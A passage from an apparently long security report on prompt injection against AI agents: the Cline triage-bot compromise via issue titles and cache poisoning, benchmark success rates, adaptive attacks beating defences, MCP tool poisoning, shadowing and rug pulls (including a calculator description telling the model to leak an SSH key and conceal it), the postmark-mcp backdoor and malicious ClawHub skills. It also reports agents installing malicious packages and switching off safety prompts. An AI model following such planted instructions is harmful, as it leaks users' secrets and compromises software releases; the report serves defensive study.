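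| The code poisons the cache | He had used the technique on other projects | Nightly jobs failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February |
| The nightly job exposes the tokens | Cline's job files gave it access to them | The sender of an anonymous email claimed to have two of them |
| A token publishes a release | The registries' rules allowed it | Version 2.3.0 appeared on 17 February |

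The failed nightly jobs showed a distinctive sign of Cacheract. Khan considers the triage bot the most obvious way in, but he isn't certain. Bargury recovered the deleted issue but not the script that its package fetched, and neither he nor Cline has published a log of the tokens leaving the machine. Khan ran his tests on Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer current, and he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

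Bargury is highly confident that the unknown account carried out the attack, and thinks its owner was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws for rewards. The account had also probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters. A bounty hunter might well choose a harmless payload, but would usually stop before sending it to real users.

### The permission that mattered most

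Bash was the only permission whose removal would have stopped the attack. Without it, Claude could not have installed the package even if it had acted on everything in the issue title, and the cache would not have been compromised. Cline accepts that letting a model run shell commands in a job that reads strangers' text is equivalent to letting every GitHub user run them.

A triage bot needs to read files and make a few requests to GitHub, such as replying to an issue. Khan recommends allowing only those actions and removing the tools for writing and editing files. This seems wise, because a bot that can change files on a machine may be able to alter something that a later step runs.

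Other changes would have worked less well. Letting only trusted collaborators trigger the bot would have kept strangers from attacking it, but the bot could no longer have answered strangers' bug reports, which was much of its purpose. Removing the cache from the nightly job would have protected the publishing tokens, but the attacker could still have run code and stolen the key for Claude.

Cline removed the AI triage jobs and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. It says future bots will be read-only and have no command line. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works.

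GitHub has since closed the path through the cache for all its users. It announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (26 June 2026) that jobs outsiders can trigger on the main branch may still read the shared cache but can no longer write to it. Other changes, made largely in response to npm malware that spreads by stealing tokens, affect further steps of the attack. GitHub reports that npm version 12 disables both installation scripts and packages fetched directly from code repositories by default. Disabling installation scripts would have stopped the script in Cline's version 2.3.0, and either default would have stopped the package in the issue title. Maintainers can also require a person to approve each new npm release, so that a stolen token alone is not enough to publish one, but they have to turn this on.

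### Bots in other projects

Many projects had similar bots. Before the attack on Cline, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* had described the vulnerable pattern and reported that it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Google's repository for its coding agent, Gemini CLI, had the same problem, which Google fixed within four days.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest survey, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They built a program that follows outsiders' text through a job's steps and ran it on 13,392 job files from 10,792 repositories. In 881 files, such text reached a model or a later script. Effective restrictions on who could trigger the job protected 362 of these. The researchers checked the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, 343 of them previously unknown. In 86.5 per cent of the exploitable cases, the attacker's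 text could enter through an issue's title or body.

Only 103 of the 496 resembled Cline's bot, with a stranger's text steering an agent that had tools. In 419 cases, including 26 of those 103, the danger came from a later script that acted on the model's answer, so even a model with no tools can be dangerous.

The rates differ greatly between the ready-made components that projects use to add a model to a job:

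| Component | Job files using it | Exploitable | Share | Built-in control over who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Google's Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Anthropic's basic Claude Code component | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| OpenAI's Codex | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic's full Claude Code component | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

Cline used the last of these and switched its protection off. The table suggests that a safe default prevents many mistakes, although part of the gap may exist because projects use the components for different work. Wang and colleagues confirmed the flaws by examining the files, not by attacking the projects. They also did not study cache poisoning, so nobody knows how many of the 103 similar bots could have led to release credentials.

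Other projects were also hard to reach. Of the 187 previously unknown cases that the researchers tried to report first, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for reports. The researchers formally reported the other 85 and received 26 replies. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases.

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran real jobs in temporary repositories instead of only reading job files. They tested bots built on Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, and each was vulnerable to at least one serious attack in the configurations they used. They report that leading models increasingly resist instructions planted in an issue or in the description of a proposed change. Their most serious attacks put the instructions somewhere the bot trusts more. An outsider proposes a code change that includes an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, and the bot reviewing the change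 loads the file as the project's own guidance.

A bot can also leak data without changing a release. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an issue in an organisation's public repository could make GitHub's own Agentic Workflows reveal data from the organisation's private repositories.

The case closest to Cline's involves OpenAI. Wang and colleagues' May survey used the bot that labels issues in the Codex repository as its main example of the flaw, which OpenAI had acknowledged. In November, Worty and Madder (2026) demonstrated an attack through that bot in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. Their planted text made the bot run code inside a sandbox, so unlike Cline's attacker, they first had to break out of it. They then read secrets from the machine's memory, poisoned the cache and gained control over the future contents of OpenAI's official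 npm package for Codex, which developers download millions of times a month.

Worty and Madder published no malicious release, and OpenAI allowed them to describe the attack. The two had begun working together about six months earlier, so the attack may be older than GitHub's restriction on the cache. Their company, Depi, sells a service that looks for such paths, and the company had already warned customers about this one. The customers thought the warning was a false alarm because they couldn't believe Codex was vulnerable.

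## How often planted instructions succeed against current models

The attacks on Copilot and Cline worked because a model followed instructions in a stranger's text. Demonstrations like these show that an attack is possible, but rarely how many attempts failed first, whereas controlled tests include both successes and failures. In tests published in 2026, the success rate of planted instructions ranged from about 0.2 per cent of attempts to more than 80 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences in test design.

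### How a test works

A tester gives an agent an ordinary task, plants an instruction in something the agent will read, and checks whether the agent carries it out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios of this kind, which the organisers designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. In one scenario, a fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

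The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, counted either by scenario or by attempt. If an attacker makes 15 attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds eight times, each in a different scenario, the rate is 8 per cent by scenario but only about 0.5 per cent by attempt. The result also depends on who writes the attacks, what counts as success, and whether the agent has protections beyond the model's own resistance.

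### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies publish many of their results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two quite different tests. In the first, the attacker was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. Its indirect attacks succeeded in 0.21 per cent of attempts against Astra, down from 3.77 per cent against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so Astra had already faced this kind of attacker in training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the GPT-5.6 figures apply to OpenAI's test environments and aren't the probability of a breach in real use.

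The security company Gray Swan ran the second test with OpenAI's safeguards switched on. The test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions earlier in the year, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The larger number of attempts explains only part of the gap between 0.21 and 8.5 per cent. If each of fifteen independent attempts had a 0.21 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder for Astra to resist, even though the competitions took place months before its release, so nobody could have tailored the attacks to it.

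Anthropic's models have improved too. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, the model's results were similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test in the card. But it warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

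### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 1 per cent per attempt, 100 attempts give the attacker about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
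|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat quotes figures from a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the chance would have passed that level by the eighth. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent.

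A likely reason for the slow rise is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, where an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, the average success rate is 1 per cent after one attempt and still 1 per cent after a hundred. Applying the formula to an average rate therefore tends to overstate how much repeating the same attack helps. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first.

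The outcomes of attempts on different victims are also linked. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 10,000 people whose assistants all run the same model, and the model follows the instructions in such emails 1 per cent of the time. The expected number of successes is 100 whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the outcome depends mostly on the wording, the attacker may get no victims with one email and thousands with the next.

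Attackers can try repeatedly, so it matters whether a published success rate is the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one does. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41 per cent, against 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied's summary doesn't specify which measure it uses. If 0.41 per cent is the share of attempts, 200 independent attempts would have a 56 per cent chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios, all 200 attempts failed in nearly every scenario.

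### Coding agents and malicious issues

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) found much higher rates in coding agents with their normal protections in place. It tested six combinations of agent and model, using Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests used 696 malicious variants of six legitimate issues from two Python projects, according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*. Every variant was run on every combination, and the agent carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of the 4,176 runs, or 66.5 per cent.

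*IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026) breaks the results down by what the issue asked for:

| Unsafe action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a malicious package | 96.6% |
| Change settings to switch off safety prompts | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that runs later | 59.8% |
| Start thousands of processes to exhaust the machine | 24.9% |

Installing a package is routine in software development, which may be why the agents almost never refused. The setting also favours the attacker, because when Ines asks her assistant to fix a reported bug, she wants it to act on the report, and an extra step in the report can look like part of the job. An agent summarising her inbox has less reason to follow instructions in a marketing email.

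Writing the text in Mandarin, in capitals or in white letters on a white background made little difference to how often the attacks succeeded. They also worked equally well in five of the six places where the researchers put them, including PDFs, web pages and code comments. In the sixth, the hidden description of an image, only 16.7 per cent succeeded.

Singh and colleagues attribute almost all refusals to the models rather than the software around them. Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 carried out 41.1 per cent of the attacks, the lowest published rate. But the product seems to matter as well, because OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex carried out 84.8 per cent of the attacks in Codex Desktop and 66.5 per cent in Cursor. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses, and found that the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of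 weaker ones.

*V³AST-Bench* has 212 pairs of tasks and checks what the agent changed rather than what it reports. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 92.0 per cent of the tasks that measured ability, but caused verified harm in 20.9 per cent of the risky ones. Some of the risky tasks have the user ask for the harm directly, so the second figure isn't an injection rate. Models were generally worse at detecting attacks planted in content than harmful requests from users.

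The 66.5 per cent figure is a weak guide to other projects because, as Promptfoo points out, all 696 variants come from six issues and the researchers used only one wording for the developer's request. The models tested are also no longer current. To tell whether a newer model is more resistant, a tester has to keep the attacks and the harness the same. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method, based on a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable and uses adaptive attacks.

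### Why fixed test sets flatter defences

Many researchers test a defence with a fixed set of known attacks. A defence can do well against them because its developers had the same attacks in mind when they built it. A real attacker who fails can try a different attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Some defences were against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the others were against prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

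The researchers used an automated search in which a language model wrote several versions of an attack, a program scored how close each came to working, and the model rewrote the best ones for another round of scoring and rewriting. They also trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for attacks that worked, and held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
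|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

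With fixed attacks, the success rates had been as low as 1 per cent for the first two and 2 per cent for MetaSecAlign.

Adaptive attacks can get past filters by making the instruction look like ordinary business text. One successful attack used a note saying that company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain file. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way. A filter strict enough to catch such notes would also block many genuine ones.

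MELON checks the agent's actions rather than the wording of the text. It runs the task a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from planted text. The search evaded MELON by adding a sentence that told the agent to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising.

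Unlike a stranger emailing Ines, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the detector's confidence score for each attempt. The results show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but they don't measure how often ordinary attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

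Later work has made adaptive attacks easier to automate. In *PISmith* (2026), every fixed attack failed against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, but an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning reached a 95 per cent success rate. The comparison is slightly uneven because the fixed attacks had one attempt, while the trained attacker was also scored on ten.

Automated attacks have outperformed human attackers in at least one test. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers. In an earlier study by Nasr and colleagues, the human participants together broke every scenario in a selection of those used, while the automated search broke 69 per cent. The scenarios and models differ, so we can't compare the two studies to measure how much automated attackers have improved. But companies and well-equipped criminals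 can now run strong attacks without recruiting hundreds of people.

Training can still make models more resistant. Nasr and colleagues note that image-recognition models became meaningfully more robust only when developers kept generating new attacks during training. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red follows a similar idea. Astra's better score on Gray Swan's attacks suggests that some of the resistance carries over to attacks from other sources.

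### When more training attacks give a weaker defence

More attacks don't necessarily make better training material. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the study that Zorz reported in November, compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks against a small open model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

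The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection. They then tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack not used in training, and recorded the highest of the three success rates. That rate was 47.5 per cent for the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5 per cent for the other.

They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy correct actions:

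| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The larger collection of successful attacks gave the weaker defence in three cases out of four, but only the first gap is large. The others are one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Still, the results show that a larger collection doesn't reliably give a better defence.

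These results don't show that training made the models worse than no training. Zorz explains that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks on them had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B. Both trained copies of Qwen resisted attacks on more than half of these tasks, so training probably helped them.

He and colleagues suspect that the attackers kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it in ways that let an attacker count as varied by rewording the same trick. RL-Hammer's developers had seen their attacker do this by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of reworded copies of one trick may learn to resist it but remain open to others.

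To check this, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. Another model scored how well the list explained attacks from a different source, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For Qwen, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's also stopped improving early. This supports the explanation, though the two collections may differ in other ways, and the scores depend on a model's judgement.

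The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives an attacker extra reward for finding new strategies. The extra reward is s × (1 − E), where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E is a score for how fully known strategies explain the attack. A reworded version of an old trick has an E close to 1, so it gets almost no extra reward. The attacker's collection reached a score of about 0.60 for Qwen. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time, on average, against agents trained with PIPETTE, but attackers that could rewrite their text about 250 times per task succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks.

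Training can also make an agent less useful. With no attack present, Llama completed 40 per cent of ordinary tasks before training, but only about 16 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on either of the first two collections. Some of its resistance to attacks may therefore have come from abandoning tasks at the first suspicious sentence, so attack success rates are hard to interpret without completion rates. Qwen completed slightly more ordinary tasks after training with PIPETTE than before.

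### What a low rate lets a platform owner assume

If a model follows planted instructions in 0.2 per cent of test attempts, its owner can reasonably expect most careless or copied attacks to fail. That rate is also a good reason to choose the model over one that follows them in 4 per cent of attempts in the same test. If real attacks resemble those in the test, a company whose agents read 5,000 planted messages a year should expect roughly ten to succeed.

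That condition is the weakest part of the estimate, because attackers choose what to send. The owner's platform may also differ from the test in its tools, instructions and safeguards. A success rate for planted text doesn't apply to a malicious skill, because the agent may treat an installed skill as trusted guidance.

A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, 300 independent attempts will all fail about 5 per cent of the time, so 300 failures can't rule out a rate just below 1 per cent. They rule out much less if the attempts are rewordings of a few attacks.

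A more resistant model makes each of the 12 routes through Ines's assistant harder to use but closes none of them. If one of those routes leads to her company's release credentials, a stranger can keep opening issues until one fools the model, so she needs a limit that still holds when that happens.

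## Two malicious tool servers: the WhatsApp demonstration and postmark-mcp

In the attacks on Copilot and Cline, the planted text was in material the model was working on. An MCP server can put text in front of the model before any work begins, because the harness loads descriptions of the server's tools into the prompt. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated that such a description could make an agent send a user's WhatsApp messages to a stranger. Five months later a security company found that postmark-mcp, a real MCP server, was copying its users' outgoing email to its author. The server's own code did the copying, so the attack didn't involve misleading a model.

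### How a server's descriptions reach the model

When Ines connects an MCP server, her harness requests a list of its tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, each entry has a name, a schema for the tool's inputs, and usually a plain-language description. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a weather tool with a short phrase as its description and a city name or zip code as its only input.

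The harness puts these entries into the prompt, along with those from every other connected server. If Ines asks about the weather in New York, the model requests a call to the weather tool with that city as the input, and the server runs its own code to produce a result. The model normally receives only the tool's entry and the results, not the code.

A tool's description is meant to influence the model. An honest one might tell the model to look up a customer's number before using the tool. But a description can also discuss other tools or the user's private files. The model reads the description even if it never calls the tool, so a hostile one can take effect without a call, as Totten (2026) points out in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*.

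### A calculator that asked for a private key

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, describes a tool for adding two numbers that also had a third input, "sidenote". The tool's description instructed the model to fill this input with the contents of two files, the MCP settings file of the coding tool Cursor, which often includes credentials for other servers, and the user's SSH private key, which can give access to other computers. It also instructed the model to cover this up with an explanation of how addition works. In the researchers' test, Cursor's agent read the files and passed their contents to the tool.

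Invariant Labs named this method tool poisoning. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid most of the input, including the key. The tool's code only added the numbers, so a real attacker would also need a way to collect the side note. Willison wrote a version that also sends the side note to an outside server.

A poisoned description can also delay the attack until a trigger appears in the conversation. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the description contains an instruction to forward the whole conversation as soon as the user types a common phrase, such as "thank you". An attacker could instead choose a trigger that resembles an API key or the name of an internal project, in order to receive mostly valuable conversations.

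### The WhatsApp demonstration

On 7 April, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) described two more tricks. The user in this experiment had connected both a trusted MCP server, which could read and send WhatsApp messages, and the attacker's server, whose only tool returned a random fact of the day.

The attacker's server sent a harmless description the first time it ran, and the user approved it. The second time, the server sent a new description with the claim that all WhatsApp messages had to go through a proxy number and include earlier messages as proof of the user's identity. The harness did not notify the user that the description had changed.

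When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the model called the trusted WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number as the recipient and put the chat history in the text. Cursor showed a confirmation dialog, but it identified the recipient only by phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong. The message appeared to be just "Hi" because a long run of spaces pushed the rest out of view. The attack could take only the chat history already in the model's context from an earlier request to list chats.

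The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, and the attacker's server never contacted the WhatsApp server. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox would not have helped, because it only supplied a tool description. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the attacker was the recipient.

The demonstration combines three methods that also work separately. The first is the poisoned description, which gives the model instructions. The second is what Invariant Labs calls shadowing, in which one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tools. The company had already tested this with another calculator, whose description made Cursor send the user's emails to the attacker even when the user named a different recipient. The third is a rug pull, in which hostile text or code is added after the user has checked and approved the first version. Skills and plugins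 can also change after review.

As with ChatGPT's apps, the possible combinations multiply as users add servers. With ten connected, each can interfere with the nine others, which makes 90 combinations. A user with only one server avoids this interference but could still lose a private key to the calculator.

Invariant Labs did not report a success rate for the WhatsApp attack, and it was offering early access to a security product for agents at the time. Models have since become more resistant to text planted in emails and web pages, but they may give more authority to tool descriptions.

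A second experiment, which the company added two days later, supports this. The attacker had no server and sent the user a WhatsApp message, which the agent read when it listed recent chats. The wording from the first experiment didn't work, so the researchers had to start the message with characters that imitated the end of a chat record, much as an SQL injection has to fit the command around it. The agent then leaked the phone numbers of the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack slightly harder and suggested that training may lead models to treat tool output as less authoritative than tool descriptions.

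### A real server that copied email

Companies use Postmark to send email such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had put a Postmark MCP server on GitHub, but Postmark says it had not published one on npm. On 15 September 2025, a developer unconnected with Postmark uploaded a copy to npm as postmark-mcp. According to The Hacker News (2025), the copy became malicious on 17 September with version 1.0.16, which added a single line that blind-copied outgoing email to the developer's address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

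The security company Koi found the backdoor after its monitoring software flagged the release. Koi asked the developer for an explanation, but he gave none and deleted the package from npm. The deletion didn't affect existing installations, which would keep copying email until someone removed them.

The postmark-mcp server leaked emails even when the model made no mistakes. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the server's code. The model supplied the recipient, subject and text. The code added the hidden recipient, handed the email to Postmark, and returned a message to the model saying that the email had gone to the intended person. A user who checked every input before approving the call would have seen nothing wrong, whereas in the WhatsApp attack the wrong number was visible on the screen.

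Koi says the server copied every email. But in the code Snyk reproduces, a separate tool for sending template emails adds no hidden recipient, so those emails didn't leak this way.

Snyk advised users to block the attacker's domain on their own networks, but this would not have stopped the copied emails, because Postmark's servers delivered them. Removing the package would have stopped them. Koi and Snyk both recommended searching email logs for messages already sent to the domain.

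Koi concluded that MCP's whole model is "fundamentally broken", because people give powerful permissions to tools written by strangers and agents use them without question. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) describes the attack as an old trick with an MCP twist, and notes that users of the genuine version from GitHub would have been safe. Semgrep's account fits this case better, because an ordinary email library with the same added line would have leaked messages from any program that used it, with or without an AI model. Koi's concern about agents is still reasonable, since an agent may send hundreds of emails that no person looks at. Both companies sell tools for checking software.

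### How many people postmark-mcp affected

The widely repeated figures for the attack's reach are mostly guesses:

| Figure | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,643 downloads in total | The Hacker News | Download count |
| 1,500 downloads a week | Koi | Download figure |
| About 300 organisations using it | Koi | Estimate: assumes 20% of weekly downloads were in active use |
| 3,000 to 15,000 emails copied a day | Koi | Estimate: assumes each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day |

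The total is barely larger than Koi's weekly figure of 1,500 because the package was on npm for only about ten days. It includes automated downloads, as with Cline, and downloads of the clean versions. One user may have downloaded several of those versions.

Koi assumed that 20 per cent of the weekly downloads were in active use, and the rest of its estimate depends on that assumption. If only 2 per cent were in active use, the same calculation gives 30 organisations and between 300 and 1,500 emails a day. Neither Koi nor Snyk names an organisation that lost email. The evidence that the code was malicious is very strong, but nobody has published a reliable count of the victims.

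Snyk dates version 1.0.0 of postmark-mcp to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, so all the good versions came out within about two days. Koi describes a developer who won people's trust over 15 good versions, and sensibly warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but this package had no such history. A long list of versions can look like a long record of reliable service, and a careful user would have learned more from the release dates than from the version number.

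### Which checks would have caught each attack

Invariant Labs recommends that harnesses pin both the server and its tool descriptions, using a hash to detect changes. Pinning only one of them would have missed one of the two attacks:

| Check | WhatsApp demonstration | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the package to a reviewed version | Misses it, because the same program sent both descriptions | Keeps out version 1.0.16 |
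| Compare each description with the approved one | Detects the change | Misses it, because only the code changed |
| Show the user the inputs to each call | Helps only if the user notices the number or scrolls across | Misses it, because the code added the recipient later |

A hash can show that something has changed since the user approved it, but not whether the approved version was safe. The calculator's description was malicious from the start, so pinning it would have kept the attack in place. Somebody still has to read the full description before approving it, but many harnesses showed users only a shortened version when Invariant Labs did its tests.

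Pinning also works less well for remote servers, which run on someone else's computers. *Why MCP security is different* explains that a malicious operator can change a remote server's descriptions at any time, or on a timer, without the user doing anything. A local server normally changes only when the user installs an update, which they can inspect first, though few people do. The harness can compare a remote server's descriptions but has no package to pin. If the operator of a remote email service changed the server's code to blind-copy emails to another address, neither check would detect it.

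### What the protocol requires when a description changes

The Model Context Protocol lets servers change their lists of tools, for example to add a feature. The client, which is the part of the harness that talks to the server, can ask to be notified of changes, and a server that offers these notices should then send them. The specification does not require the client to compare the new descriptions with the old ones or ask the user to approve them again. A malicious server could also skip the notice and supply the changed list when the client next requests it.

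The version of the protocol released on 28 July 2026 lets a server state how long a client may keep the tool list before requesting it again, and the specification's example uses five minutes. The Model Context Protocol announcement presents this as a way to avoid unnecessary requests. Caching the list may delay the arrival of a hostile description, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to inspect that description.

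A proposal called SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) reports that the proposal was still open on 1 May. The July specification has no field for such a hash. A malicious server could publish a new hash along with its new description, so the client would have to keep the old hash and compare the two. A client can already make this comparison by hashing each description itself.

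The protocol lets servers label their tools, for instance as read-only or destructive, and a harness can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. But a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway, as the protocol's maintainers acknowledge in a March 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must not rely on labels from servers they have no reason to trust.

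The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, instead of labels, to guarantee that a tool can't leak data. In both the WhatsApp attack and postmark-mcp, however, the data left through a service that the agent was supposed to use. Network controls that allowed WhatsApp and Postmark would also have allowed the stolen messages and the blind copies. A useful limit would have to cover who can receive a message as well as which service can send it.

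The maintainers also point out that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are in the same session. Several proposals would add labels for private data and untrusted content, so that a harness could detect when a session has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. These labels could help when honest servers form a dangerous combination, but a malicious server like the fact-of-the-day one would presumably have labelled its tool harmless.

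### What the agents' own software does

The specification leaves most of these decisions to the software that runs the agent. In April 2025, Invariant Labs found that some clients showed users a description when they first connected a server, but didn't tell them about later changes. In March 2026, the maintainers wrote that most clients still treated a server as trusted once it was installed. In June, Totten reported that the operator of a remote server could still rewrite a description and get it to the agent without the client prompting the user again.

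According to tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session* (2026), most harnesses request the list of tools only once per session, because the descriptions are long and rarely change. A changed description would then have no effect until the next session. This wouldn't have stopped the WhatsApp attack, which began only at the server's second launch.

Approval can also fail when someone changes the settings on the user's own machine. Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?* describes CVE-2025-54136, a flaw that Check Point researchers found in Cursor. When a user approved an entry in the MCP settings, the approval was tied to the entry's name and not to the command it ran. An attacker who could edit the settings could therefore replace the command, and the entry would still be approved.

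If users had to approve every change again, they would tend to approve without reading, because connectors change often, as PromptArmor found, and most of the changes are probably harmless. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction and prefer to rely on sandboxes. A harness could ask less often by ignoring spelling corrections and requesting approval only when a description mentions another server's tools or a new input appears. Attackers would then try to write descriptions that don't trigger a request, so the harness would still need to limit where messages can go.

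## Malicious skills on ClawHub and other public registries

A skill consists mostly of instructions, which the agent loads in order to follow them. An attacker can therefore put malicious instructions directly in a skill, whereas the attacker in the WhatsApp demonstration had to slip them into a tool's description. In early 2026 attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's attacker installed on other people's machines. Most of these skills led to ordinary malware, much of it designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

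### How the malware reached ClawHub

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, and most of its users find skills on ClawHub. According to Snyk, publishing a skill there took a single text file and a week-old GitHub account. ClawHub had no security review and didn't require publishers to sign their skills, and OpenClaw didn't run skills in a sandbox by default. A malicious skill could also go unnoticed among the many new submissions. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) reports that submissions to the major registries rose from under 50 to over 500 a day within weeks.

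Several security teams noticed the malware in the first days of February, and one of the campaigns became known as ClawHavoc. On 2 February, Google's malware-checking service, VirusTotal, published *From Automation to Infection* (2026), which describes hundreds of malicious skills among about 3,000. A single account had published 314 of the malicious ones. Three days later, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk (2026), reported 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984. The security team Antiy CERT later counted 1,184 malicious skills.

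Snyk's total is smaller than VirusTotal's count for one account because the Snyk team counted only skills it had checked by hand, and it didn't have time to check everything its scanner flagged. If VirusTotal's 314 were all separate skills in the collection that Snyk scanned, that account had published about 8 per cent of everything on ClawHub.

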